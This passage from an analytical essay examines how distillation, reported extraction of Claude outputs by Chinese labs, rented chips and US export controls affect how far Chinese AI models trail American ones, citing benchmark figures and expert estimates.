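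Distillation, the third way, favours followers most clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek tested distillation in the R1 paper. It trained a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and separately fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
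|---|---|---|---|
| After direct RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| After distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The small model learned far more from R1's answers than from its own trial and error. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled model also scored below R1 on all three tests, and smaller distilled models fell further behind. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on AIME, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%.

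According to Epoch AI, the saving from distilling R1, measured against pretraining compute, was severalfold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Ho regards the MATH figure as a product of one narrow test. He guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. This matches the threefold advantage left unexplained in the sixteenfold gap, though both estimates are rough. Ho also points out that a model cannot learn to act well in many different environments from another model's transcripts alone, so a lab that is behind still has to build those environments and run its own RL.

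In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fake accounts to extract Claude's answers. It counted about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total only 1.2 billion tokens. By Anthropic's count, copying Claude's answers can therefore explain much more about MiniMax than about DeepSeek. But Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for RL, and a grade can be valuable even though it takes few tokens.

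A further accusation came in the summer, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's poor results in hacking as support for his claim. This is weak evidence, because a company that had done little RL on hacking would get the same results without distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and so has an interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the companies' training records.

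ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The term covers distillation, published methods, copied training environments, gossip and stolen secrets. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories. That estimate is one author's judgement. If it is right, the leaders' large fleets of chips are part of what makes the followers' models cheap, which weakens the claim that R1 made such fleets unnecessary.

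### Two readings of export controls

R1 started an argument about whether American restrictions on chips had failed. In a January 2025 article for the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor argued that they had. In his view, the restrictions gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to do more with less, which led to DeepSeek's efficient model, so the controls cost American chip makers sales and encouraged the innovation they were meant to prevent. Smuggling and renting chips weaken the controls further.

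There is good evidence for part of the argument that the chip shortage helped DeepSeek. The company designed V3 around the H800's slow connections, and the shortage plainly shaped its engineering. But the argument also assumes that DeepSeek did better with fewer chips than it would have done with more, which nobody can check. With more chips, the same engineers could have tested more ideas. They might have been less careful with compute, but Liang's complaint about the ban suggests that he would have accepted that risk.

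Amodei and Lennart Heim, who was then at the research organisation RAND, argue that critics judged the controls too early. A company can keep using chips it bought before a rule took effect, and the United States allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023. V3 is therefore weak evidence about the later rules. Amodei thinks DeepSeek's reported fleet combines chips that were legal when it bought them, chips that were still legal in January 2025 and some that were probably smuggled. He thinks the controls are meant to keep China from acquiring millions of chips, and that they can do so even if it acquires tens of thousands.

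Heim adds that a chip shortage mainly limits scale. A company with a few thousand good chips can train one strong model, as DeepSeek did, but it will struggle to run many experiments or to serve the model to hundreds of millions of people. Benchmarks measure the best answer from one copy of a model, not how many copies the company can run, so its lag on benchmarks can stay short while the gap in deployed AI grows.

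Chinese developers have described the problem similarly. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that American companies devote large amounts of compute to next-generation research, while most of his team's compute goes to meeting customer demand. Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap might be widening. Tang had little commercial reason to say this, since Z.ai had listed its shares that week, but both men would benefit if pessimism persuaded the Chinese government to help them get more chips.

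Renting has been an important way around the rules, because a Chinese company can train a model in a foreign data centre without importing chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened rules on such rentals. This has left data centres in Asia with spare capacity, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If rented Nvidia chips helped keep the lag short, the figures for Chinese compute before this change were too low, and Chinese technique was less exceptional than it looked.

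Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months. It bases this partly on Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, which it presents as a general gap although the figure covers only cyber tasks. It also cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, on which the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. The index had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores, so the trend is hard to judge.

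In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. American companies are building far larger data centres, and they can increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research. Chinese chip production could narrow the gap over a longer period. A longer lag would fit the view that chip controls take effect with a delay, but it would not isolate the effect of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation, so Chinese laboratories may be losing a source of training data as well as rented chips.
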